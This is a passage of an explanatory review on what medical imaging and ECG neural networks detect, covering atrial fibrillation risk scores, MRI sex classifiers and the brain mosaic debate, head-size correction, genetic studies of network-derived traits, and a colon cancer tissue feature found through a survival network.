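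The maps also conflict with an earlier analysis by Suzuki's group, which used hundreds of ECG measurements and found that the P wave, the QRS complex and the segment around the T wave were about equally important. The group suggests that aging or hardened arteries had also changed the ventricles, in which case the atria are only part of the explanation.

### Comparison with a clinical risk score

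Khurshid and colleagues also compared their network with CHARGE-AF, a risk score based on 11 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure. They tested how well each predicted atrial fibrillation within five years, or within two years for UK Biobank participants.

| Information used | Massachusetts General | Brigham and Women's | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF | 0.802 | 0.752 | 0.732 |
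| ECG network | 0.823 | 0.747 | 0.705 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.746 |

The network predicted atrial fibrillation about as well as the clinical score, CHARGE-AF. On the D² scale, CHARGE-AF alone achieved roughly 74% to 87% of the separation of a model combining the two. Mass General reports that adding the network to CHARGE-AF significantly improved predictions at the two Boston hospitals but not in UK Biobank (p = 0.28).

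The network's scores correlated with CHARGE-AF scores at 0.61 and 0.66 at the hospitals and 0.41 in UK Biobank. These correlations would be expected if the network detected age, the effects of blood pressure, and something else. The additional signal may be atrial disease, but it could also be a better measure of the same risk factors than a single blood pressure reading provides.

Atrial disease is a good physiological hypothesis for how the network detects hidden atrial fibrillation from an ECG, and it has partial support. Much of the signal overlaps with known risk factors, and what the network detects beyond them remains unexplained.

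Researchers could test the atrial explanation by measuring the size and scarring of the atria in people without atrial fibrillation and then following them. If the network's score still predicted the disease among people with similar atria, age and blood pressure, the network would have to be detecting something else. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, from August 2026, relates the network's score to ultrasound measurements in patients who all have documented atrial fibrillation. Differences between their scores can help show why the network misses some patients with the disease.

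## What do brain MRI classifiers of sex show about the brain?

Classifiers can tell a person's sex from a brain scan with over 90% accuracy, but much of that accuracy comes from men's larger heads. The rest comes from small differences in many features, each of which overlaps heavily between men and women. Researchers largely agree on this but still disagree about whether there are "male brains" and "female brains".

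Software usually divides each magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan into regions and measures the gray matter, which contains most of the nerve cells' bodies, and the white matter, which contains the long fibers that connect them. Many of the classifiers are simple formulas applied to these measurements, so researchers know which measurements they use.

### Two meanings of sexual dimorphism

A sexually dimorphic feature, in the strict sense, comes in two forms with little overlap, as genitals do. People also use the term more loosely for any average difference between the sexes. *Sex beyond the genitalia* (Joel, Berman and colleagues, 2015) uses the strict sense and adds a second condition for whole brains, under which a "male brain" would need the male form of nearly all its features.

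They tested both conditions on more than 1,400 brains. Men and women overlapped extensively in every region, so no region met the first condition. To test the second, they took the few features with the largest sex differences in each dataset. They defined the "male end" of a feature as the range occupied by the most extreme third of men, and the "female end" as the range occupied by the most extreme third of women. They then counted how many people had features at both ends, and how many had all their features at one end or all in between.

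| Measurement | People | Features | Effect sizes (d) | Features at both ends | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray matter volume, Tel Aviv | 281 | 10 | 0.70–0.84 | 35% | 6% |
| Gray matter volume, pooled international data | 855 | 10 | 0.51–0.69 | 39% | 5% |
| Thickness of the cortex | 267 | 7 | 0.41–0.56 | 24% | 10% |
| Volume without head-size correction | 267 | 12 | 0.94–1.04 | 23% | 6% |
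| Direction of water movement in tissue | 138 | 11 | 0.73–1.05 | 25% | 6% |
| Strength of connections | 138 | 7 | 0.66–0.96 | 48% | 1% |

Joel and colleagues conclude that most brains are "mosaics" of features, some more common in women, some more common in men and some common in both. By their strict count, however, people with features at both the female and male ends of the range were a minority in all six analyses. They were a slight majority in only one age group, 18- to 26-year-olds in the international data. Most people without features at both ends had a mix of intermediate features and features from one end.

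A result in the same paper shows that a low consistency score doesn't rule out two well-separated groups. The researchers applied the consistency test to ten activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows, that other psychologists had chosen because students' participation differed so much by sex. Men and women formed two almost separate groups in these data, yet 55% of the students had features at both the male and female ends and only 1.2% were fully consistent.

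### The replies of 2016

The journal published several replies. In one of them, *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016) used scans of 1,566 people aged 19 to 35. They fitted a logistic regression to the thickness and volume of brain regions in 1,166 of them, then tested it on the other 400. It identified sex correctly 93% of the time, compared with about 58% for always answering "woman".

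They agree with Joel and colleagues that brains don't divide strictly into male and female, but argue that categories rarely depend on one decisive feature or on uniform members. For example, no single physical characteristic reliably separates cats from dogs, and dogs vary enormously. Rosenblatt (2016) makes this point statistically in *Multivariate revisit to "sex beyond the genitalia"*, arguing that two groups can be perfectly separable even if no single variable separates them.

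Del Giudice, Lippa and colleagues (2016) criticize the consistency test in *Joel et al.'s method systematically fails to detect large, consistent sex differences*. The blog post *no male and female brain types* (Mind Hacks, 2017) reports that a follow-up analysis of Joel's data identified sex with 69% to 77% accuracy. In an earlier online critique, Del Giudice's group applied the test to the faces of different primate species. Only 1.1% to 5.1% of the faces were fully consistent, although the species are clearly distinct.

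Joel (2015), in *Response to "Mosaic Brains?"*, considers this a validation of her method because none of the primate faces had features at both ends. Consistency was therefore still more common than mixture, which is her criterion. In the critics' simulations, mixture was more common unless the sex differences or the correlations between features were extremely large. Joel takes this to mean that two distinct types are very unlikely to exist outside the genitals. It also means her test would miss differences that most people would call large.

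Joel had acknowledged since 2011, before Chekroud and colleagues published, that a brain can reveal a person's sex. But she says a person's sex doesn't reveal what combination of features their brain has. In their formal reply, Joel, Persico and colleagues (2016) add that sex clearly affects the brain, but that this doesn't mean there are two types of brain.

### Why both results can be true

Suppose men and women differ by d = 0.5 on each of 20 independent brain measures. The formula for combining features gives D² = 20 × 0.25 = 5, so a classifier using all 20 measures would have an accuracy of Φ(√5/2), or 87%. The table applies both sides' tests to these invented measures.

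| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much do men and women overlap on one measure? | 80% |
| How often does one measure identify sex correctly? | 60% |
| How often do all 20 together identify it correctly? | 87% |
| How many people have measures at both the male and the female end? | 98% |
| How much of the variation in one measure does sex explain? | 6% |

The fourth row follows from how Joel defined the ends. On any one measure, 33% of men are at the male end and about 17% are at the female end. Almost every man therefore has at least one of his 20 measures at the male end. The chance that he has none at the female end is 0.826²⁰, or about 2%. Practically nobody has all 20 at the same end.

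It is also much easier to predict a person's sex from 20 weakly related brain measures together than to predict any one of those measures from the person's sex. If each person is a point in a space with 20 dimensions, one for each measure, two men are typically 6.3 standard deviations apart, while a man and a woman are 6.7 apart. A classifier can use that small extra distance because it always lies in the same direction.

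Real brains are less mixed than this example. If ten features were independent and had the effect sizes of the Tel Aviv sample, about two thirds of people would have features at both ends, but Joel and colleagues found 35%. The features therefore vary together to some extent. Sex needn't be the reason, since the left and right halves of a structure, for example, tend to be large or small together.

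Joel's group later reported in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure* (2018) that its own classifier identified sex with about 80% accuracy. The paper also reports that the brain types typical of women are typical of men too, and that only some rare types differed greatly in frequency between the sexes. It concludes that studies of typical brains should not use sex as a variable by default, whereas Chekroud and colleagues recommend including it when analyzing brain measurements. The disagreement is now mostly about what "type" should mean and which statistics neuroscientists should use, and a more accurate classifier can't settle either question.

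### How much of the signal is head size?

Men have larger heads than women on average, so head size is the first covariate to rule out. When Chekroud and colleagues left out their measures of head size, accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%. Head size could still be inferred from the volumes of brain regions, since larger heads contain larger regions. When they instead used regression to remove the effect of head size from every measurement, accuracy fell to 70%.

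Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*. They identified sex from the volumes of cortical regions with 86% accuracy, which fell to 65% after they removed the effect of total gray matter volume. In each study, only about an eighth of the separation between the sexes remained, as measured by D².

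The result depends on how researchers correct for intracranial volume. Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, compared several methods on 116 gray matter volumes in 444 men and 444 women, then checked which sex differences reappeared in an independent sample.

| Correction | What it does | Removes head size fully | Differences that replicated |
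|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the raw volume | No | 45% |
| Proportions | Divides by the volume inside the skull | No | 68% |
| Power-corrected proportions | Divides by that volume raised to a fitted power | Yes | 93% |
| Residuals | Subtracts the volume expected for that head size | Yes | 93% |

Dividing a region's volume by head volume doesn't properly correct for head size, because regions don't grow in proportion to the head. If a region's volume rises with head volume to the power of 0.7, a head 10% larger has a region only about 7% larger, so division makes the region look about 3% too small. Since more men have large heads, this would create a sex difference even if men and women with heads of the same size had identical regions. With either of the two methods that worked, all the remaining sex differences were below d = 0.3.

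Correcting for the volume inside the skull can reverse which sex has the larger brain region. In *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood* (2026), this volume was 10.4% larger in men, and most brain regions were also larger in men. Adjusting for skull volume reversed the sex difference in 14 of 19 regions. A statement such as "women have a larger hippocampus" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the correction.

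Matching means comparing men and women whose heads are the same size, which avoids the choice of formula. In *Marked effects of intracranial volume correction methods on sex differences*, Pintzka, Hansen and colleagues (2015) used a matched group of 304 men and women as the standard for judging the formulas. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* applies matching to classifiers. Accuracy was 92% in the group used for training and 85% in another group. Cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) gave over 95% accuracy for all 3,300 or so people.

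These figures are far above the 65% and 70% that remained after regression. One likely reason is that the study matched people on the volume inside the skull, which includes fluid as well as brain tissue. In *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood*, men had more fluid and women more gray matter after adjustment for skull volume. A classifier could therefore still use the total amount of gray matter, whose effect Liu and colleagues had removed. Matching people on total gray matter too would test this explanation.

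A classifier can also use the proportions between regions. Suppose the sizes of two regions have a correlation of 0.9 within each sex, and one region is slightly larger in men (d = 0.3) while the other is slightly larger in women (d = 0.3). Either region alone would identify sex correctly 56% of the time. But because the two sizes normally go together, the difference between them helps identify sex, and using both regions raises accuracy to 75%. A classifier with enough data to learn such patterns can therefore be highly accurate after a proper correction for head size, even if every regional difference is small.

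Eliot and colleagues argue in a 2021 review that male and female brains differ little apart from size. According to *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*, Williams and colleagues replied that many of the studies in that review were small and had adjusted poorly for brain size. In their own data from 40,028 people, sex differences remained in total brain volume, surface area and other measures after adjustment, and height accounted for only 39% of the sex difference. But a sample that large can detect differences as small as d = 0.03, so Eliot could be right that the differences are small and Williams could be right that they exist.

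### Brain activity and white matter

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is active. Head size affects this signal less directly than it affects measurements of brain volume, but movement in the scanner, breathing and heart rate also change the signal, and any of them could differ by sex. *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks* (Leming and Suckling, 2021) presents a way to balance several such confounders at once. Its neural networks used UK Biobank scans and identified sex better when people were resting than when they were doing a task.

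Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization*, applied deep learning to functional scans of people with autism to look for patterns that distinguish females from males and predict symptom severity. In 2024, Srikanth Ryali, a member of that team, and colleagues published a deep-learning study of sex differences in functional MRI.

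*Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked in 3,355 people aged 5 to 23. In all four datasets, males had stronger links between brain networks, and females had stronger links within them. The clearest difference within networks was in the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when a person isn't concentrating on an outside task. Because the pattern appeared in all four datasets, it is unlikely to be an accident of one scanner or sample, although differences in how much males and females moved during scans could still contribute.

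Researchers can study white matter with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along fibers than across them, so the scan contains information about structures far too small to see. Chen, Bayanagari and colleagues (2024) applied deep learning to such scans in *Deep learning with diffusion MRI as in vivo microscope reveals sex-related differences*.

Head size can affect even measures of microscopic structure. The scanner averages the signal over small cubes of tissue that are the same size for everybody. Smaller brains have thinner bundles of fibers, so more of the cubes contain both a bundle and its surroundings. A network could then use the blurred edges to estimate brain size, and use that to predict sex. Training on men and women matched for head size would reduce the problem.

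### Is there one scale from female to male?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a brain that is more typically male in one respect is also more typically male in others. Their data on 978 adults aged 22 to 37 consisted of scans taken during seven tasks, brain volumes, and 86 measures of behavior.

| Information used | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| Activity specific to the seven tasks | 88% |
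| Activity during the gambling task alone | 79% |
| Activity during the movement task alone | 61% |
| Raw volumes | 86% |
| Volumes relative to total gray matter | 65% |
| Behavior | 91% |
| Behavior without grip strength | 76% |

The sex difference in average activity depended on the task in 296 of 360 cortical regions. When the researchers grouped these regions into four clusters, the significant sex differences within single tasks were between d = 0.2 and 0.5. The accuracy of classifying sex from activity may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the regions using the same people they later tested the classifier on. They could check for this problem only with brain structure, where choosing regions using UK Biobank data gave nearly identical results.

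The probability each classifier assigns to a person's actual sex also measures how typical that person is of their sex. The correlations between these scores for brain activity, volume and behavior were all below 0.07. If brains lay on a single scale from female to male, a person with a high score on one should usually have high scores on the others. Fewer than 7% of women and 2% of men were classified correctly by all 16 models.

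This is better evidence for Joel's view than the original consistency test, because it doesn't depend on where anyone draws the male and female ends. It isn't conclusive, since measurements of activity during a task can vary when the same person repeats the task, and such noise weakens correlations. But it shows that high accuracy is weak evidence of a common type. If relative volume, activity and behavior provide independent information, a classifier that combined them would reach about 97% accuracy by the formula above, even though no single scale underlies all three.

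### Cause and behavior

A classifier trained on adults can't separate the effects of chromosomes and hormones from those of upbringing, because all of them correlate with the sex label. Joel and colleagues use the term "sex/gender" for this reason. They also cite animal studies in which the effect of sex on a brain feature changed or reversed under different living conditions.

The age at which a sex difference appears in the brain only slightly narrows down its possible causes. Filippi, Giedd and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in human deep grey matter microstructure emerge during adolescence*, used a form of diffusion MRI to study structures deep in the brain. The timing they report is consistent with an effect of puberty, but boys and girls also spend those years in increasingly different ways, which could contribute. Comparing adolescents of the same age at different stages of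 puberty would help separate these explanations, as would following the same people over time and recording their hormones, activities and schooling.

The link to behavior is weaker still. Liu and colleagues mapped how brain activity related to 57 of their behavioral measures, separately in men and women. The maps were mostly alike. They differed at the 5% threshold in 29 of 399 combinations of task and behavior. Chance alone would produce about 20, and none of the differences survived correction for the number of tests. The few possible exceptions weren't concentrated in behaviors that differ between the sexes. In these data, a woman whose brain activity looked typical of men was hardly more likely than other women to behave in ways typical of men.

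## What do genetic studies add to a signal learned by a network?

Genetic studies can suggest which tissues and biological processes a network's score reflects. However, many of the variants they find also influence eye color, height or other traits that affect the image. Researchers have checked only some of the results in new groups of people.

The standard method is the genome-wide association study, or GWAS. People's DNA differs at millions of positions, and at each of these variants a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular version. A GWAS tests the variants one at a time with a formula like this:

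trait = b₀ + b₁ × copies + covariates

If b₁ is clearly different from zero, the variant is associated with the trait. With ten million variants, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 500,000 false hits, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, so a hit identifies a stretch of DNA, called a locus, but not which gene in it affects the trait.

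A genome-wide association study (GWAS) needs the same measurement for tens of thousands of people. A network can supply it quickly, and the measurement can be a score that nobody can explain. Inherited variants are fixed at conception, so smoking, illness or a bad camera can't change them, and neither can the score. If variants that raise an ECG score lie near genes for the heart's ion channels, for example, electrical conduction is probably part of the signal. But a variant can affect the score by any route that changes the image, including eye color in a retinal photograph.

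### Measuring a known trait in more people

The safest use of a network is to measure something that doctors already understand. *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery* (Alipanahi, Hormozdiari and colleagues, 2020) used a network to measure the cup-to-disc ratio, which is the height of the hollow in the optic disc divided by the height of the whole disc. A large ratio is a sign of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The team trained the network on 81,830 photographs from outside UK Biobank, which eye specialists had graded. On UK Biobank photographs, its measurements had a correlation of 0.89 with experts' grades.

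The network processed all 175,337 UK Biobank photographs in less than an hour. A GWAS of its measurements in 65,680 participants of European ancestry then found 156 loci. These included 62 of the 65 loci found in an earlier study of about the same size, for which two ophthalmologists had graded UK Biobank photographs by hand.

That agreement is weaker evidence because both studies used photographs from UK Biobank. But Alipanahi and colleagues also found all 22 loci from a separate study of 23,899 Europeans. They combined their variants into a genetic score and tested it on 5,868 people from Norfolk, whose optic discs had been measured with a laser scanner. The score explained 10.6% of the variation in cup-to-disc ratio, significantly more than a score based on the ophthalmologists' grades. The team didn't test the 92 new loci one by one in other people, but together the variants clearly predict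 the real trait.

The earlier study found fewer loci partly because it relied on human grading. The two ophthalmologists' grades for the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.75.

### How a network's errors affect a GWAS

An imprecise network makes real associations harder to detect. The strength of the evidence for a variant, measured by a statistic called χ², is roughly

χ² ≈ N × r² × q

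N is the number of people, q is the share of the real trait's variation that the variant explains, and r is the correlation between the network's output and the real trait. A p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a χ² of about 30. If r is 0.8, r² is 0.64, so the study has about as much power as one with perfect measurements and 64% as many people.

Alipanahi and colleagues' data fit this rule quite well. When they trained the network on only a tenth of the photographs, its correlation with experts' grades fell from 0.89 to 0.83. By the formula, that should have the same effect as losing 13% of the participants. The number of loci fell by 16%, from 156 to 131.

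The rule assumes that the network's errors are unrelated to the variant. The next table shows what happens when this assumption fails, using an invented study of 65,000 people with r = 0.8. Variant A explains 0.06% of the variation in the real trait. Variant B has no effect on the trait, but it darkens the retina, which explains 1% of the variation in the network's errors.

| Variant | χ² with perfect measurements | χ² with the network's output |
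|---|---|---|
| A: affects the trait | 39 | 25 |
| B: affects only the network's errors | About 0 | 234 |

The study misses the real association and finds a false one with extremely strong statistical support. Errors make up 36% of the variation in the output, so variant B explains 0.36% of that variation, six times the share of the trait's variation that variant A explains. Adding more people would eventually reveal variant A's association, but it would also strengthen the statistical support for the false one.

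Something similar may have happened elsewhere in the same study. The network also estimated how likely a specialist would be to refer a patient for suspected glaucoma. Alipanahi and colleagues ran a second GWAS on this estimate, adjusting for the cup-to-disc ratio to see what else the network had detected. They found eight loci, including *OCA2*–*HERC2*, a region with a major effect on eye color (p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁶⁶), and *TYR*, a gene needed to make pigment.

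The researchers note that both loci are also associated with the thickness of the inner retina, which people can't measure from an ordinary photograph. They suggest that the network detected signs of glaucoma that human graders can't see, which would be of medical interest. But pigment also changes the color of the photograph, and the network may have been more likely to predict glaucoma for some colors. Repeating the GWAS with retinal color as a covariate would help distinguish the two explanations.

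### Retinal age and a gene in flies

A network that predicts age doesn't measure a trait that doctors can check by hand, so researchers who run a GWAS of the predicted-age gap have to work out what the trait is from the associated loci.

Ahadi, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis*, trained a network called eyeAge to predict age from EyePACS photographs and applied it to UK Biobank. In a GWAS of 45,444 people of European ancestry, they found 12 loci at the usual significance threshold and 28 at a looser one of 10⁻⁶. Common variants accounted for 11% of the variation in the gap between predicted and actual age.

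The strongest locus contains three genes. A statistical analysis of the region pointed to one small deletion, which lies inside the gene *SH3YL1* but is associated with the activity of all three. The researchers followed up *ALKAL2*, another of the three genes, because earlier work had shown that suppressing a related gene, *Alk*, makes fruit flies live longer.

The researchers suppressed *Alk* in the flies' nerve cells by two methods. Two weeks later they put the flies in a 30 cm tube in a dark room, shone a light at one end, and a minute later counted how many were in the third of the tube nearest the light. With either method, significantly more of the flies went toward the light than in the control group. The drug that activated the genetic change had no effect on flies that lacked the change.

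This is unusually thorough for a signal learned by a network, but the fly experiment is still far from explaining what the network detects in photographs. Healthier flies may also walk better, which would improve their score on this test. *ALKAL2* makes a protein that activates the ALK receptor, while the fly gene makes the receptor itself, so the experiment tested the pathway rather than the human gene. It also couldn't show whether the human deletion ages the retina or only changes how it looks.

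There is some evidence for a change in appearance. *iGWAS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ran a GWAS on the average red, green and blue levels in the center of UK Biobank retinal photographs and found loci including one at *SH3YL1*. This doesn't refute the aging explanation, because the locus was much more weakly associated with color than the main pigment genes were, and retinal color may change with age. But the fly experiment would look much more relevant if the locus were still associated with eyeAge after adjustment for color.

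Ahadi and colleagues also found the pigment gene *OCA2*, and they warn that some pathways may appear in their results because eye color affects the quality of the photograph. They also found that people whose retinas looked old for their age did significantly better on a test of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with faster aging.

Genetic findings about the age gap replicate only partly. *Genomic determinants of biological age estimated by deep learning* (Huang, Syed and colleagues, 2025) compared 31,271 UK Biobank participants with 8,034 people from the Scottish GoDARTS study. The genetic correlation between the age gaps in the two groups was 0.67, where 1 means that variants affect both in the same way. Combining the groups identified 13 loci associated with the gap. The findings of Trofimova and colleagues also replicated only partly.

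### Genes behind an ECG risk score

In *Genetic Susceptibility to Atrial Fibrillation Identified via Deep Learning of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) used genetics to examine what Khurshid's network for predicting atrial fibrillation detects besides the risk factors in the clinical score CHARGE-AF. They calculated the network's score and the CHARGE-AF score for 39,986 UK Biobank participants without atrial fibrillation, then ran a genome-wide association study (GWAS) on each score.

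| Result | ECG network | CHARGE-AF |
|---|---|---|
| Loci found | 4 | 19 |
| Loci already linked to atrial fibrillation | 2 | 0 |
| Variation accounted for by common variants | 13% | 36.5% |
| Genetic correlation with atrial fibrillation (standard error) | 0.35 (0.14) | 0.19 (0.09) |
| Rise in atrial fibrillation per standard deviation of genetic score | 7% | 12% |

One of the network's two known loci contains *TTN*, the gene for titin, a protein that heart muscle needs in order to contract. The other contains *SCN5A* and *SCN10A*, genes for sodium channels, which carry the heart's electrical signal. The CHARGE-AF loci are mostly associated with body size and the other risk factors in the formula, as expected, since the score is calculated from them.

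Wang and colleagues conclude that the network's score reflects genetic mechanisms more specific to atrial fibrillation. The known loci support this, but the genetic correlations add little support. The difference between them is 0.16, about the same as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In 424,411 other UK Biobank participants, the genetic score based on CHARGE-AF had the stronger association with actual atrial fibrillation. This doesn't contradict the claim about specificity, because CHARGE-AF is much more heritable and therefore easier to predict from DNA.

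The network's other two loci, near *VGLL2* and *EXT1*, had not been linked to atrial fibrillation before but were already known to be associated with height. Tall people have a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, and a network can estimate body size from an ECG. To test whether height affects the network's score, Wang and colleagues used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants as a kind of natural experiment. If height does affect the score, variants that make people taller should also raise the score, and those with larger effects on height should raise it more. All five versions of the test supported an effect of height, and four supported an effect of P-wave duration.

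The genetic results therefore pointed to both plausible heart biology and a covariate that can be recorded with a tape measure. The P wave result fits the idea that the network detects changes in the atria. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* also fits this idea, as it found genetic correlations of 0.34 to 0.62 between a network's estimates from the ECG and MRI measurements of the left atrium.

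A GWAS of atrial fibrillation itself in the same 39,986 people found no associated loci, because only 510 of them developed it within five years. The network's score provides more statistical power because it gives every person a graded value, but it only captures risk that is reflected in the ECG. The strongest common genetic signal for atrial fibrillation lies near the gene *PITX2*, and the GWAS of both scores missed it. Wang and colleagues note that no GWAS of an ECG trait has found it either. The loci they did find still need to be replicated in other people.

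### Features that nobody chose

Some researchers train a network without labels to reduce each image to a list of numbers, then run a GWAS on each number. This could reveal biology that no doctor has thought to measure, but a locus may be associated with a feature that nobody can describe.

One method, transferGWAS, takes these numbers from a network trained for some other purpose. Applied to retinal photographs from UK Biobank, it found 60 loci, seven of them new candidates for eye traits and diseases. *TransferGWAS of T1-weighted brain MRI data from UK Biobank* applied the method to 36,311 brain scans, using networks trained on other people's brain scans or on everyday photographs. It found 289 loci, 11 of them with no previously reported associations. Some of the 289 are associated with bone density, presumably because a scan of the head also shows the skull.

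Xie and colleagues used 40,000 retinal photographs from EyePACS to train a network to turn each photograph into 128 numbers that were similar for a person's two eyes and different for different people's eyes. They reasoned that features shared by both eyes are more likely to be inherited than a speck of dust or a shadow. The methods section also mentions a smaller training task, grading diabetic eye disease, so labels may have had some influence on the features. The researchers then applied the network to photographs from 65,629 white British participants in UK Biobank.

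The 128 learned features were associated with 14 loci, many of them involving pigment genes such as *HERC2*, *TYR* and *TYRP1*. Two others lie near *FLT1* and *EPHB4*, which are involved in blood vessel growth. The three average color levels, which can be measured without a neural network, were associated with 34 loci in the same people, including seven of the 14. The network was good at telling people apart, which is easy to do by color.

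The team counted a locus only if it passed the threshold in both eyes, and described the second eye as a replication. This helps exclude errors in single photographs. But a person's two eyes have the same genes, so a variant that is by chance more common among participants with dark retinas will show up in both. Testing for such a chance association requires a different group of people.

*Autoencoder-based phenotyping of ophthalmic images highlights genetic loci influencing retinal morphology* (Sergouniotis, Diakite and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learned to compress OCT scans of the retina. The features it learned were associated with 118 genetic loci in 31,135 people, and 41 of these were also significant in a separate replication study.

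REGLE uses a variational autoencoder, as FactorECG does. *Unsupervised representation learning on high-dimensional clinical data improves genomic discovery and prediction* applies REGLE to two kinds of recording, the curve of breath in a lung test and the pulse measured with light. GWAS of the learned factors found both known and new loci, and genetic scores based on the factors improved disease prediction in several biobanks. Its preprint, *Unsupervised representation learning improves genomic discovery and risk prediction*, describes the factors as only partially interpretable. But training keeps them nearly uncorrelated, so a GWAS of one factor mostly doesn't repeat the results for another.

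### Retinal vessels measured directly

Measured vessel traits are a useful comparison with features learned by a network because their meaning is known. *GWAS on retinal vasculometry phenotypes* reports 119 loci for the width and twisting of retinal vessels. Of these, 89 are associated with how twisted the arteries are and only two with how wide they are. A network that combined both properties into one unnamed feature would hide that difference.

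A named trait also lets researchers ask clearer questions about cause. Mediation analysis can't show whether changes in the retinal vessels raise blood pressure or higher blood pressure changes the vessels. In the vessel study, the genetic evidence suggested that factors behind twisted arteries raise diastolic pressure, and not the reverse. The factors probably act on arteries throughout the body, so this doesn't mean that the retina controls blood pressure. Other researchers can test this claim, but nobody could make a similar one about an unnamed feature such as the 57th number in Xie and colleagues' list.

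Ortín Vela, Beyeler and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypic and genetic characteristics of retinal vascular parameters*, also studied the genetics of measured vessel traits and their links with disease. *Sex-specific disease association and genetic architecture of retinal vascular traits*, a later paper, analysed such traits separately by sex and reports that they were more heritable and had more loci in women. It also reports the first association between a retinal vessel trait and the X chromosome. Higher heritability makes loci easier to find, so it may explain why more were found in women.

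These differences are interesting because networks seem to rely on the vessels to tell male from female retinas. But the differences are in how much genes contribute to variation within each sex, so they don't explain why the average woman's vessels differ from the average man's.

Measured traits have some of the same weaknesses as learned ones. Xie and colleagues warn that retinal color may have affected earlier GWAS of vessels and optic discs, which also found an association at *HERC2*–*OCA2*. Background color can affect how software traces the vessels.

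### Ancestry and loci that were already known

Ancestry can create associations at many loci. Suppose a network gives higher scores to people from one part of the world because their retinas are darker. Every variant that is more common in that population will be associated with the score, including variants that have nothing to do with the eye. Researchers usually limit the study to people of similar ancestry and adjust for principal components, which are numbers that summarize the remaining genetic differences between populations. Ahadi and colleagues did both, and a standard check found little sign of distortion from population structure. These precautions can't remove the effect of variants in a pigment gene such as *OCA2*, because those variants change the photograph itself.

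A study limited to Europeans also can't show whether its results apply to anyone else. In *Deep-learning-derived glaucoma-related endophenotypes enable novel genome-wide genetic and functional discovery*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a network on OCT scans from glaucoma patients and applied it to 47,908 UK Biobank participants of European, African and Asian ancestry. They found 36 loci in the Europeans and 43 when they combined the groups.

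Known loci are often more helpful than new ones for explaining a hidden signal, though papers tend to emphasize the new ones. Earlier studies had already linked the loci near *VGLL2* and *EXT1* to height, which gave Wang and colleagues a hypothesis to test. Without those studies, the team would have known that the score was associated with these loci but not what the association meant.

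## Have any signals become features that doctors can score?

At least one signal has become a feature that doctors can score. A network trained to predict survival from colon cancer led researchers to a tissue pattern in which tumor cells lie close to fat. Pathologists can find it with an ordinary microscope, and patients who have a lot of it tend to die sooner. Doctors cannot yet score most other candidates, usually because nobody can say exactly what to look for.

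A signal has to meet four conditions to count as a scorable feature:

1. Someone can name the feature.
2. A written definition tells a reader when it is present.
3. Readers who apply the definition to the same images mostly agree.
4. Their scores predict the outcome in new patients, without the network.

Some earlier cases come close. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female retinas judged whole photographs instead of scoring each feature. In macular edema, software rather than people measured the color change around the fovea.

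Researchers usually report agreement as κ (kappa), because two readers can agree often by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each call a random 10% of slides positive, they agree on 82% of the slides, mostly because both call them negative. Their κ is 0, while perfect agreement gives 1.

### Tumor cells beside fat

The colon cancer feature began with a system that predicts deaths from stage II and III colorectal cancer, which has not spread to distant organs. After surgery, doctors must decide which of these patients need chemotherapy, and many stage II patients don't benefit from it. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed the system using slides from 3,652 patients in an Austrian archive. One network found the tumor on each slide, and another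 gave the patient a risk score based on small patches in and around it. The second network was trained only on how long patients survived, without labels showing which tissue patterns mattered.

Nine known facts, including the tumor's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the risk scores. To find out what else the network used, the team used a second network that recognizes similar-looking patches to sort the patches into 200 groups. They measured how much of each patient's tumor belonged to each group. Together, these 200 measurements explained 73% of the variation in scores in one test set and 80% in another.

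This method is easier for pathologists to work with than a heat map because they can look at many patches from the same group, taken from different patients, and describe what the patches have in common. One group had an average risk score of 2.76, far above the next highest at 0.97. Its patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumor cells next to a substantial amount of fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumor-adipose feature (TAF).

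The table shows how well the network and the amount of TAF, measured by software, predicted death from the cancer within five years.

| Information used | AUC, 1,239 patients from the same period | AUC, 738 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.698 | 0.686 |
| Amount of TAF | 0.661 | 0.682 |

On the D² scale used earlier, TAF alone reached 64% of the network's separation in the first group and 95% in the second. But the network was not very accurate, so its separation was easier for a single feature to match.

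TAF may partly reflect how deeply the tumor has grown, since the outer part of the bowel wall contains fat. Doctors already record this depth, but TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumors were in the same depth category. Wulczyn and colleagues also suggest that it could reflect obesity, an effect of fat cells on the tumor, or the shape of the tumor's edge.

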